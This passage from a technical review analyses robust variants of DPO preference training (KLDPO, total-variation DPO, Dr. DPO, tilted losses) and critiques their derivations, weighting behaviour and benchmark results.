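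The figures assume that the adversary can only use pairs from the training data. Without this restriction, the worst-case loss under total variation is infinite for any unbounded loss, as *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves, because the adversary can move a small share of the probability to points with arbitrarily high loss. The DPO loss has no upper bound, so a total-variation version only makes sense if something else limits the margins or the available pairs.

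*Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey that includes robust DPO among its applications, stresses that the choice of set, as well as its radius, determines which shifts a method protects against. It also lists systematically wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO. Every set in the table has this limitation because each moves weight towards high losses, but the sets differ in how much weight a few wrong labels can receive.

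### KLDPO

Xu and colleagues presented KLDPO, the best-known method with KL weights, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It works on a single dataset and needs no information about which group of users a pair comes from, unlike methods that reweight whole groups. In every training step, KLDPO

1. computes the loss of each pair in the batch,
2. gives each pair a weight proportional to exp((ℓ − average loss)/τ), and
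3. updates the policy with the weighted sum of the losses.

In KLDPO, the user chooses the temperature τ directly, and the radius doesn't appear in the algorithm. With τ fixed, the weights are equal at the start of training and more unequal later.

The published algorithm leaves some doubt about whether the code normalises the weights. Subtracting the average loss multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so it makes no difference once they are normalised. Yet Xu and colleagues collect the losses from all their processors to compute this average over the full batch, and they report that this makes the weights less noisy. That suggests that the code skips the normalisation. If so, the weights would add up to more than the number of pairs in the batch, and the updates would grow as the losses spread out.

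The algorithm also doesn't specify whether the weights are held constant when the weighted sum is differentiated. If they aren't, each pair's gradient gains an extra factor of 1 + (ℓ − weighted average loss)/τ. In the ten-pair example at τ = 1, this factor is 2.0 for the flipped pair and −0.7 for the other nine, so the update would push the policy away from nine correct labels.

### What the theory guarantees

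Xu and colleagues prove that the error in KLDPO's parameters shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples in the dataset. For plain DPO the error shrinks like n^(−1/2). If the bound is accurate, halving the error takes four times as much data for DPO and sixteen times as much for KLDPO. The two errors have different targets, because each is measured from the parameters that method would learn from unlimited data. The result assumes log-linear policies, which turn a linear score into probabilities with a softmax. It also assumes that every distribution in the ambiguity set covers the feature differences between responses well enough for the loss to curve upwards in all directions.

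The slower rate comes from the method of proof. For plain DPO, the gradient of the average loss has an explicit formula and can be shown directly to be close to zero at the true parameters. This argument fails for the robust loss because the adversary's choice changes with the parameters. Xu and colleagues instead bound the difference between the robust loss on the sample and on the whole population, which is of order n^(−1/2). Because the loss curves upwards, the squared distance between the parameters is then also of order n^(−1/2), so the distance itself is of order n^(−1/4).

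The slow rate therefore probably comes from the proof technique rather than from robustness itself. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) supports this view. It recovers the faster rate for a robust method called DRO-REBEL, using a finer argument restricted to policies close to the optimum. DRO-REBEL fits differences in reward by regression, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to KLDPO.

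A more serious weakness of the KLDPO bound is a factor of exp(L/τ), where L is the largest possible loss and τ the lowest temperature considered. The amount of data needed for a given error is proportional to this factor. L is at least 0.69, the loss of a pair with a margin of zero, so the factor exceeds 10^60 at τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues use in their experiments. The bound is meaningless at such temperatures, so only experiments can show whether KLDPO works well there.

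### KLDPO under preference shift

Xu and colleagues used GPT-2, the smallest of their models, for the experiment that shifts from fear to anger. DPO did best when the evaluation matched the training labels, and its performance fell sharply as the evaluation moved towards anger. KLDPO's performance stayed stable over the whole range and was better than DPO's under shift. The same was true of Wasserstein DPO, their other method, whose adversary can alter the pairs themselves.

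The next experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities, such as honesty and verbosity. The training labels were based on an equal mixture of two qualities. Xu and colleagues evaluated the models on five scores, three of which were not used in training, and both robust methods beat DPO on all five. However, the qualities of a good response tend to occur together, so a method could improve on the unseen scores by learning the training preferences better, without being more robust to a shift.

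For the largest experiment, they generated ten responses to each prompt from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and paired the one that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They tested the trained models on a leaderboard of six benchmarks. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 0.005 | KLDPO, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
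| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| MUSR (reasoning in several steps over a story) | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| MMLU (professional knowledge) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The gains on IFEval and MATH are large, but so is the loss on MUSR. KLDPO did about as well as DPO on one of MUSR's three tasks, the murder mysteries (0.54 against 0.56). Its score fell from 0.40 to 0.26 on questions about where people think an object is, and from 0.35 to between 0.24 and 0.28 on assigning people to teams. Xu and colleagues acknowledge slightly worse results on a few tasks when they discuss the 1B model. For the 8B model, they emphasise the mathematics and don't mention the drop.

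The MATH result also needs caution. After DPO, the 8B model scored 0.03 and the 1B model scored 0.08. A model eight times as large is unlikely to be worse at mathematics, so the DPO run probably damaged the 8B model or the format of its answers. If so, KLDPO avoided that damage, which is useful but different from preparing the model for new preferences. The results don't include a comparison with the model before preference training, which would settle the question.

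The pattern is weaker on the smaller models. IFEval rose from 0.55 to 0.74 for the 3B model and from 0.48 to at most 0.56 for the 1B model, while MUSR fell by 0.01 to 0.03. The other scores changed little, apart from MATH on the 3B model, which rose from 0.08 to 0.19.

These benchmarks test abilities, not the preferences of a different population, and better scores show that the training transferred well to other tasks. The leaderboard data also contained hardly any outliers by ArmoRM's standard, because each label separated the best of ten responses from the worst. That is the most favourable situation for a method that gives more weight to high-loss pairs.

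The temperatures were very low relative to the losses. With β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, if two pairs' log-ratios differ by 2, their margins differ by 0.02 and their losses by about 0.01, which makes one weight seven times the other. A few pairs may therefore dominate a batch.

### Total variation in practice

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, developed total-variation versions of DPO and of both stages of RLHF, mainly to prepare models for prompts that differ from those in training. Their algorithm draws a small batch of pairs, finds the worst-case weights within the radius and takes a step along the weighted gradient. They compute the weights with a general convex optimisation package, although sorting the losses would be enough.

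Computing the weights within each batch makes the estimated worst-case loss slightly wrong, because a small batch doesn't contain the dataset's worst pairs. Mandal and colleagues prove that this error is at most of order √(log n/n) for a batch of n pairs. DPO with log-linear policies needs about 1/ε² steps, with about 1/ε² pairs per batch, to come within ε of the best robust loss, so it uses about 1/ε⁴ pairs in total.

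They trained Gemma 2B on 400,000 pairs from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two responses, and the DPO models on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs and the HHH-Alignment and MT Bench datasets. A radius of zero means ordinary training.

| Radius ρ | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH-Alignment | DPO, MT Bench |
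|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.6 | 56.2 | 63.8 | 69.3 | 64.1 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The reward model's best average, at ρ = 0.2, is only 0.6 points above ordinary training, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.5. Accuracy rises from 66.8 to 71.4 on reasoning questions but falls from 45.0 to 42.5 on difficult chat questions. The average drops sharply from ρ = 0.4 onward, and at ρ = 1.0 the reward model does worse than chance. A radius of 1.0 does not limit the adversary, so each step trains only on the worst pair in its batch.

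Mandal and colleagues also report a gain of 23.4 points on one group of reasoning questions, but it comes from a single run at ρ = 0.4. Over five runs at that radius, average accuracy on all the reasoning questions was 52.1, well below the 66.8 of ordinary training, so that run was not typical. For reinforcement learning, they used 5,000 pairs and the robust reward model with the matching radius. The best radius, 0.1, raised the HHH-Alignment score from 66.9 to 68.1 and the MT Bench score from 59.9 to 61.6. Scores showed no clear trend at larger radii.

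The DPO results look better but are harder to interpret. The best scores are 3.3 points above ordinary DPO on MT Bench and 1.4 points above it on HHH-Alignment. But performance also keeps improving with the radius on Unified-Feedback, where there is no shift, up to the point where only one pair per batch counts. Preparing for a shift should normally reduce performance on the original distribution somewhat. Most likely, ordinary DPO had not finished learning, and concentrating on badly fitted pairs acted like a higher learning rate, because the gradients of different pairs partly cancel when many are averaged. This is more plausible because Mandal and colleagues took their training settings from earlier work and tuned them very little. Ordinary DPO with a tuned learning rate would be the right comparison for judging how much of the MT Bench gain comes from distributional robustness.

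## Why does Dr. DPO lower the weight of badly fitted pairs when other robust methods raise it?

Dr. DPO ("distributionally robustifying DPO") uses the same divergence and exponential weights as KLDPO, except that its weights fall as the loss rises. Because of this one change of sign, the policy trains on the nearby distribution that it already fits best. Wu and colleagues, who presented Dr. DPO at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025 as a defence against flipped pairs, nevertheless describe it as training for the worst case, as Xu and colleagues do with KLDPO.

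### One sign in the objective

Wu and colleagues replace the loss in the DRO objective with the log-likelihood of the label, h = log σ(m), but keep the maximum over nearby distributions:

max over Q in U(ρ) of E_Q[h].

Since h = −ℓ, the distribution with the highest log-likelihood is the one with the lowest loss. The whole training problem is therefore

min over π of min over Q in U(ρ) of E_Q[ℓ].

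The weights follow from the same kind of calculation as for KLDPO. If β′ is the price of each unit of divergence from equal weights, the problem for n pairs is to

minimise Σ q_i ℓ_i + β′ Σ q_i log(n q_i), subject to Σ q_i = 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero, with a multiplier for the constraint, gives

q_i = exp(−ℓ_i/β′) / Σ_j exp(−ℓ_j/β′).

With these weights, log(n q_i) equals −ℓ_i/β′ minus the logarithm of the average of exp(−ℓ/β′). The weighted losses in the two sums then cancel, which leaves the Dr. DPO loss:

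L = −β′ log[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓ_i/β′)].

A very large β′ gives plain DPO. As β′ goes to zero, only the best-fitted pair counts. Wu and colleagues need only one extra line of code, because differentiating L produces the weights. The code averages over a batch, so a pair's weight depends on the other pairs in its batch.

The Lagrangian in Dr. DPO's printed derivation adds the divergence penalty to a quantity that the method maximises, when it should subtract it. That sign would give weights proportional to exp(ℓ/β′), as in KLDPO. The next line of the proof has exp(−ℓ/β′), which matches the code, so the sign in the Lagrangian is probably a misprint.

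### Which pairs still pull on the model

For the DPO loss, exp(−ℓ/β′) is σ(m)^(1/β′). Multiplying this weight by the gradient coefficient of plain DPO gives the combined coefficient, up to normalisation:

σ(m)^(1/β′) · σ(−m).

Wu and colleagues intend the first factor to reduce the impact of "incorrect" pairs and the second to boost "mismatched" ones. But both factors depend only on the margin m, so the two kinds of pair differ only in how low their margin is.

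The temperature β′ sets the margin below which Dr. DPO starts to reduce a pair's influence. The product is largest at m = −log β′, where the model gives the label a probability of 1/(1 + β′). Above that margin, a pair gains influence as its fit gets worse, as in plain DPO, but below it the pair loses influence. At the default β′ = 1, the turning point is m = 0, so a pair starts to lose influence once its label's probability drops below 50%. The threshold is 33% at β′ = 2 and 67% at β′ = 0.5.

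The table gives the unnormalised coefficients of five methods, each relative to its own value at m = 0:

| Margin m | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Plain DPO | Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | Dr. DPO, β′ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1.46 | 1.07 | 0.79 | 0.42 |
| −3 | 20 | 1.91 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
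| −10 | 22,000 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.0002 | Practically 0 |

Dr. DPO's coefficient approaches zero when the margin is very large in either direction. If the margin gradient has bounded length, the method is therefore redescending, unlike plain DPO. In the earlier ten-pair example, the flipped pair's share of the summed coefficients falls from 28% under plain DPO to 19% at β′ = 5, 9% at β′ = 2 and 2.5% at β′ = 1.

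The long-run effect is stronger than these shares suggest. Suppose again that ten labels concern one comparison and nine favour response A. If θ is the margin in favour of A, the pulls of the two groups balance when

9 · σ(θ)^(1/β′) · σ(−θ) = σ(−θ)^(1/β′) · σ(θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = log 9 · β′/(β′ − 1).

This is the KLDPO result with τ replaced by −β′. At β′ = 2 the margin is 4.39 and the model gives A's label a probability of 98.8%. Dr. DPO therefore exaggerates the majority preference compared with plain DPO, which gives 90%, whereas KLDPO weakens it, giving 75% at τ = 1.

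At the default β′ = 1, the formula has no finite solution, so the margin grows for as long as training continues, even if only 51% of the labels favour A. Below 1, a finite solution exists, but training moves the policy away from it on either side. With β′ = 0.5 and nine out of ten labels for A, the solution is θ = −2.20, and a policy that starts below it keeps moving towards B. Training starts above it, at θ = 0, but a policy that other pairs have already pushed below −2.20 won't return.

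The exaggeration is an error only if the label for B reflects a real preference. If one person in ten really prefers B, plain DPO's 90% is correct, and Dr. DPO makes the preference for A look nearly unanimous. If an annotator misclicked and everybody prefers A, 90% is too low and a very large margin is correct.

### Tilted losses

KLDPO and Dr. DPO belong to a single family of objectives. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replaced the average loss with

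R(t) = (1/t) · log[(1/n) Σ exp(t ℓ_i)],

where the number t is the tilt. A tilt of −1/β′ gives exactly the Dr. DPO loss. A tilt of 1/τ gives the worst-case objective for a fixed temperature τ, and plain DPO is the limit as t goes to zero. For small tilts, R(t) is roughly the average loss plus t/2 times the variance of the losses. A negative tilt therefore rewards a policy for fitting some pairs much better than others.

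In DPO, the exponential of −ℓ is the probability the model gives to a label, so each objective in this family maximises a type of mean of these probabilities. Plain DPO maximises the geometric mean, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 the arithmetic mean, and the worst-case objective at τ = 1 the harmonic mean. In the ten-pair example, these means are 56%, 66% and 30% respectively. A single label with a probability near zero brings the harmonic mean of ten labels close to zero, but it can lower the arithmetic mean by at most 10 percentage points.

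Research on tilted losses explicitly distinguishes the purposes of the two signs. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, associate a positive tilt with fairness and a negative one with robustness to outliers. They tested each on a task suited to it, with data arriving one sample at a time. Negative tilts suppressed planted outliers in linear regression, and positive tilts found more members of a rare class with little loss of precision. Li (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, also connects tilted losses to CVaR and DRO. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) gives a theoretical analysis of training data shifted by noise or outliers, and it allows unbounded losses, including the DPO loss.

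### Optimism as a method

The inner minimum in Dr. DPO is known in operations research as distributionally favourable optimisation. Jiang and Xie (2021), in *Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, propose evaluating a decision under the most favourable distribution in a set when the data contain "endogenous outliers", scenarios in which the decision's loss becomes extremely large or even infinite. Usual DRO overemphasises such scenarios. Preference data are closely analogous because a pair's loss depends on the current policy, so which pairs look like outliers depends on what the policy has learned.

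Other fields have used the same idea. *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample* (2021) lists applications in reinforcement learning, online decision-making and constructing confidence intervals. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) describes its exponential down-weighting of negative updates as "optimistic", but distinguishes it from a standard ambiguity set because the total weight can shrink.

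There is a good argument for optimism when the data are corrupted. If a share ε of the pairs are outliers, deleting them leaves a distribution whose KL divergence from the full dataset is log[1/(1 − ε)], which is 0.22 for 20% outliers and 0.51 for 40%. An ambiguity set with at least this radius contains the clean distribution, so a search over the set could find it. But the search returns the distribution on which the policy has the lowest loss, and this needn't be the clean one. If the policy has learned something wrong, the pairs that would correct it lose the most weight.

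Optimism also makes the optimisation harder. Jiang and Xie (2024), in *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization*, point out that the inner minimum often destroys convexity, the property that ensures any local minimum is also global. The tipping point at θ = −2.20 is a small example of this. With the ten labels, plain DPO has one optimum, while the loss of Dr. DPO with β′ = 0.5 keeps falling in two directions.

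A method can also use both signs. Jiang and Xie combine a favourable distribution, to handle outliers, with a worst-case one, to improve performance on new data. *DORO* (2021) does something similar for machine learning. It assumes that a share ε of the training data is arbitrary and computes the worst-case risk on the easiest 1 − ε of the examples, leaving out the hardest as likely outliers. Dr. DPO uses only the favourable distribution, so its objective does not prepare the policy for a change in users or prompts.

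### The claim to be a worst case

Wu and colleagues illustrate their reading with two pairs, a clean one with h = −0.1 and a flipped one with h = −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, and the weighted sum of h rises from −1.1 to −0.2. They conclude that the weights are more reasonable and "qualify as a worst-case distribution". But these weights lower the total loss from 1.1 to 0.2, whereas a true worst-case distribution would put all the weight on the flipped pair and raise the loss to 2.0.

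The toy example also overstates the method's effect at the default setting. At β′ = 1, the clean pair gets a weight of 1.42 and the flipped pair 0.58. After multiplication by σ(−m), the flipped pair still contributes 2.7 times as much to the update as the clean one, because the clean pair is already well fitted. Under plain DPO, it would contribute 6.6 times as much.

The same confusion affects the theoretical guarantee. According to Theorem 4.2, the loss under any distribution in the ambiguity set, including an ideal one with correct labels, is at most the Dr. DPO loss plus a sampling error that vanishes as the dataset grows. This can't be right, because the set includes the training distribution, and the Dr. DPO loss can never exceed the average loss under that distribution. In the ten-pair example, the average loss is 0.59 and the Dr. DPO loss at β′ = 1 is 0.41, and more data of the same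 kind would not close this gap.

The proof goes wrong because it bounds the expected value of h, a log-likelihood, and calls it a loss. It also gives the Dr. DPO loss the opposite sign from the definition used in training and drops a term β′ρ. With these points corrected, the argument for the whole population gives

E_Q[ℓ] ≥ L − β′ρ for every Q in the set.

So, apart from a constant, the Dr. DPO loss is a lower bound on the ideal loss. A low value means that the policy fits some nearby distribution well, but the loss on correctly labelled data could still be high. The sampling error term is also wrong as printed, because it contains the upper limit of h as a factor. Since h is the logarithm of a probability, this limit is at most zero. The error term is therefore zero or negative, even though it should bound an absolute difference.

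Wu and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that plain DPO resists pointwise noise. They treat the RLHF objective as a DRO problem, with the reference policy in place of the training data and the trained policy in place of the nearby distribution. But RLHF maximises reward over the nearby policies, whereas an adversary would minimise it. In an appendix, they note that the quantity maximised in DRO is traditionally a loss but varies between applications. This explains why they call the objective DRO, but it doesn't show that maximising reward protects against a bad case.

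Their experiments with a degraded reference policy support the narrower conclusion that a smaller β works better when the reference is worse. With a reference trained only on low-quality film reviews, β = 0.01 gave better results than β = 0.1. On Anthropic's dialogues, the best β also fell as more rejected responses were included in the earlier fine-tuning. DRO is not needed to explain this, because β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference, and moving away from a bad reference is worthwhile. DPO still did significantly better with a good reference on the film reviews, so its resistance to poor text is limited even in this setting.

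### Results with flipped labels

The main experiment trained Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, on Anthropic HH, a collection of about 170,000 dialogues. Wu and colleagues randomly swapped the two responses in up to 40% of the training pairs and trained for one pass with β = 0.1. They kept β′ at 1 for Dr. DPO. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. The table also includes rDPO, which corrects the DPO loss for an assumed flip rate.

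| Flip rate | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO | Dr. DPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.63 | 64.37 | 66.22 | 2.59 |
| 10% | 62.27 | 62.72 | 65.38 | 3.11 |
| 20% | 61.28 | 62.53 | 64.19 | 2.91 |
| 30% | 58.54 | 60.56 | 62.65 | 4.11 |
| 40% | 55.23 | 57.11 | 58.83 | 3.60 |

Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy at every flip rate, but most of its lead over plain DPO exists with no added flips. From 0% to 40% flips, plain DPO loses 8.4 points and Dr. DPO loses 7.4, so only about one point of the final lead comes from better resistance to the added flips.

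Wu and colleagues attribute Dr. DPO's lead on the original data to labels that were wrong from the start. This fits the earlier finding that rDPO works better on this dataset with an assumed flip rate of 10%. But Gao and colleagues consider correct pairs harmful when they are too difficult to learn, so the lead could also come from giving those pairs less weight. Dr. DPO reduces the influence of both kinds of pair, so we can't tell from its accuracy which reduction helped.

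In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues masked or replaced between 5% and 15% of the tokens in the text. Dr. DPO's lead was between 0.4 and 1.8 points, smaller than on the original data. We would expect this because its weights depend only on the loss, and a garbled pair doesn't necessarily have a high loss.

The win rates are larger and harder to explain. GPT-4 compared the model's answers with the chosen responses in the dataset, first with the standard settings and then in a second evaluation with a generation temperature of 0.7. (This temperature controls the randomness of generated text and has nothing to do with τ or β′.)

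| Method | First evaluation, 0% flips | First evaluation, 40% flips | Second evaluation, 0% flips | Second evaluation, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 54.36 | 49.00 | 48.30 | 48.49 |
| Dr. DPO | 56.67 | 61.65 | 53.62 | 56.71 |

Dr. DPO's win rate is five points higher with 40% of the labels flipped than with none, and in the second evaluation it is three points higher. Wrong labels are unlikely to improve the training signal, especially since they lower Dr. DPO's accuracy by more than seven points.

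Chance may account for part of the increase. Wu and colleagues report no standard errors for the win rates. If they used 300 test prompts, for example, the difference between two independent win rates would have a standard error of about four points. Plain DPO's win rate on the original data also differs by six points between the two evaluations, so the measure depends heavily on the setup. But the increase appears in both evaluations, which makes chance a less convincing explanation unless both used the same trained models and a lucky training run affected both results.

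GPT-4 may also reward something that the dataset's labels don't. In one printed comparison about Christmas decorations, Dr. DPO's answer wins because it gives a detailed step-by-step guide. The guide is much longer than plain DPO's answer and includes cutting pine cones into pieces and putting them back together. If training on the original labels discourages such long answers, flipping many labels would weaken that effect and could raise the win rate. One example can't establish this, but comparing answer lengths would be an easy check.

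A third possibility is overtraining. Flips weaken the shared signal in the data, so training may stop closer to the point where the policy's text is best. Plain DPO did not improve with flips in the second evaluation and lost five points in the first, so overtraining can't be the whole explanation unless Dr. DPO is more prone to it. Dr. DPO's lead at 40% flips did not come from a larger shift away from the reference, since its KL divergence was 7.96 against DPO's 8.32. The accuracy figures are better evidence that Dr. DPO resists flips.

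Dr. DPO also did better on other data. With Llama 2 13B, it had a win rate of 63.67, compared with 59.05 for DPO and 60.54 for rDPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, where no labels were deliberately flipped, it led DPO by as much as 25 points (71.29 against 46.70). Label noise alone is unlikely to explain a lead that large. DPO lost to the reference summaries at every generation temperature, so its settings may have been poor for this task, and Wu and colleagues didn't tune either method extensively.

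They also found that the best β′ falls as the flip rate rises. This fits the position of the turning point, since a lower β′ makes the method treat more pairs as unreliable. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that β′ may need tuning for each application.

### The cost for hard pairs

Dr. DPO also gives little weight to correct pairs that the model fits badly. If the long, correct proof from the earlier example has a margin of −3, then at β′ = 1 its gradient coefficient is no larger than that of a pair at +3, which needs no further learning. Plain DPO would make the proof's coefficient twenty times as large as the easy pair's. Under Dr. DPO, the proof has little effect on training until updates from other pairs raise its margin. If the preferred answer is the shorter one in most of those pairs, the proof's margin falls further and its coefficient shrinks with it.

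Dr. DPO similarly discounts minority preferences. If 70% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a prompt and 30% prefer a tactful one, plain DPO at its optimum assigns a 70% probability to the blunt answer being preferred. Dr. DPO raises this to 84% at β′ = 2 and towards 100% at β′ = 1. The paper's main measures, accuracy and win rate, would not reveal this loss because both are higher when the model agrees with the majority.

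Dr. DPO can lower the weight of correctly labelled pairs when the flipped pairs share a feature. Suppose most of the labels on medical questions are wrong. The policy learns the wrong rule from the majority, so the few correctly labelled pairs are fitted badly and Dr. DPO lowers their weight. The experiments used random flips, so they didn't test this case.

PC-Dr.DPO, a later variant, makes the conservative side of Dr. DPO explicit. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce it in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* to train a model on questions without known answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the training pairs treat the most common answer as correct. PC-Dr.DPO compares only pairs from the same question and lowers β′ when the vote is close. They state that lowering β′ favours pairs the policy already satisfies, and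 prove that, with the margins held fixed, it never increases the weighted average of the gradient coefficients. In the ten-pair example, this average is 0.34 for plain DPO and 0.27 for Dr. DPO at β′ = 1.

Adjusting the temperature to the vote seems to help. On Qwen 2.5 3B, it raised accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, and from 72.3% to 73.3% on the larger MATH500. But a close vote only shows that the majority answer might change with another sample. When the model assigns high probability to a wrong answer, the vote looks reliable, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of their failures to repeated training on such answers.

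## When do the weights concentrate on a few pairs?

KLDPO and Dr. DPO both turn losses into weights through an exponential, which can put nearly all the weight on a handful of pairs. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone. For weights q_i that sum to one, it is

effective sample size = 1 / Σ q_i².

The effective sample size, 1/Σ q_i², equals n when all n pairs have the same weight and 1 when one pair has all the weight. If the gradients of different pairs are independent and have the same variance, the variance of their weighted average is proportional to Σ q_i². A batch of 128 pairs with an effective sample size of 4 therefore gives an update as noisy as one from an equally weighted batch of four.

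The table applies the formula to the ten pairs from earlier, nine with m = 1 and one flipped pair with m = −3. The last column uses each pair's weight times its gradient coefficient, scaled so that these products sum to one.

| Weighting | Weight of the flipped pair | Effective sample size of the weights | Effective sample size of the weighted coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.7% | 9.1 | 9.4 |
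| Plain DPO | 10% | 10 | 7.3 |
| Worst case, τ = 5 | 16% | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| Worst case, τ = 1 | 63% | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Worst case, τ = 0.5 | 96% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

At τ = 5 the weights look harmless, but the coefficients already favour the flipped pair. The update depends on the product of the two, so the last column shows what drives it better than the weights do.

Dr. DPO effectively drops about one pair in ten here, as intended. Its weights can't concentrate much further at the default setting, β′ = 1. They are then proportional to σ(m), which is at most 1, so the effective sample size is at least the sum of σ(m) over the batch. This sum is at least half the batch size as long as the policy gives the labels an average probability of 50% or more, whereas worst-case weights have no such lower bound.

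### Temperature and the spread of the losses

How concentrated the weights are depends on the spread of the losses relative to the temperature τ, since doubling all the differences between losses has the same effect as halving τ. If the losses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the effective sample size of a large dataset is exp(−(s/τ)²) times its number of pairs.

| s/τ | Effective sample size, share of all pairs | Weight held by the top 1% of pairs |
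|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 9% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 75% |

The weighting goes from harmless to extreme within roughly a factor of three in the temperature. Real DPO losses probably concentrate the weights more than normally distributed losses would. The loss flattens out for large positive margins and keeps rising for negative ones, so a symmetric spread of margins produces a long tail of high losses.

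Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1 for their Llama models, with β = 0.01. To see what these values mean, write h for the difference between a pair's two log-ratios, so that m = βh. Near m = 0 the loss falls by half of any increase in the margin, and the KLDPO weight is approximately proportional to

exp(−βh/(2τ)).

| Temperature τ | Models | Weight ratio for a loss gap of 0.05 | Standard deviation of h at which the effective sample size is 37% |
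|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1B | 1.6 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 1B | 2.7 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8B | 148 | 2 |
| 0.005 | 3B and 8B | 22,000 | 1 |

A standard deviation of 1 in h is very small. Responses could run to 1,024 tokens, and in a 500-token response, an average change of 0.2% in each token's probability shifts the log-ratio by 1. At τ = 0.005, the weights probably became very unequal early in training.

It's unknown how unequal the weights were, because Xu and colleagues don't report effective sample sizes. They describe batches of 128 pairs but mention no upper limit on the weights. The length of training is also unclear, because they report two passes over the data for KLDPO in the main text and eight in the appendix. The large gains on IFEval and MATH came from the 3B and 8B models, which also had the lowest temperatures. Because model size and temperature changed together, the benefit of worst-case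 weighting can't be separated from the effect of training on a few pairs per batch.

Very low temperatures also amplify rounding errors. Xu and colleagues loaded the Llama models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are 0.004 apart. If the losses were stored in this format, a single rounding step would change a weight by a factor of 2.2 at τ = 0.005. Training code often converts to 32 bits before computing the loss, which removes this error but not the rounding inside the model. Even in 32 bits, exp(ℓ/τ) overflows at the start of training, when ℓ/τ is 139 and the result is about 10^60. KLDPO avoids this overflow by subtracting the average loss, but a pair whose loss exceeds the average by more than 0.44 would still cause overflow unless the code also normalises the weights in a numerically stable way.

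### From equal weights to unequal ones

With a fixed temperature, the weights start out equal and become more unequal as the policy learns. The table shows this by scaling the margins of all ten pairs together, from zero to their values in the example and then to twice those values. The right-hand columns fix the radius instead of the temperature, at 0.83, which corresponds to τ = 1 in the original example.

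| Margins of the nine pairs and the flipped one | Effective sample size, τ fixed at 1 | Temperature required by a radius of 0.83 | Effective sample size, radius fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and −0.3 | 9.9 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 and −1.5 | 7.5 | 0.45 | 2.4 |
| 1 and −3 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 and −6 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

With a fixed temperature τ, training can end up using practically one pair. A fixed radius keeps the concentration constant, even in the first few steps, when the ranking of the losses is mostly noise. A sensible compromise is to set τ in proportion to the current standard deviation of the losses and to start reweighting only after a warm-up period. Standardising the margins, as reliability-weighted DPO does, has a similar effect.

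The growth in the table isn't inevitable. Worst-case weighting gives the most weight to the pairs with the highest losses, and if the policy can learn those pairs, their losses fall and the weights even out again. The losses are harder to reduce on pairs that contradict the rest of the data. Weights that stay concentrated late in training therefore suggest that some pairs in the batch conflict with the others or are too hard for the model.

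### Normalising within a minibatch

The derivation of the worst-case weights assumes that they are normalised to sum to one over all n training pairs. In practice they are normalised within each batch, which weakens the reweighting. If a batch contains a single pair, that pair always gets a weight of one, which is plain DPO.

Batch size also affects the weights. If the ten pairs are split into two batches of five at τ = 1, the flipped pair gets 79% of the weight in its own batch and none in the other, or 40% on average. The last column shows the worst-case objective, τ log of the mean of exp(ℓ/τ), averaged over batches.

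| Pairs per batch | Average weight of the flipped pair | Average value of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 63% | 1.21 |

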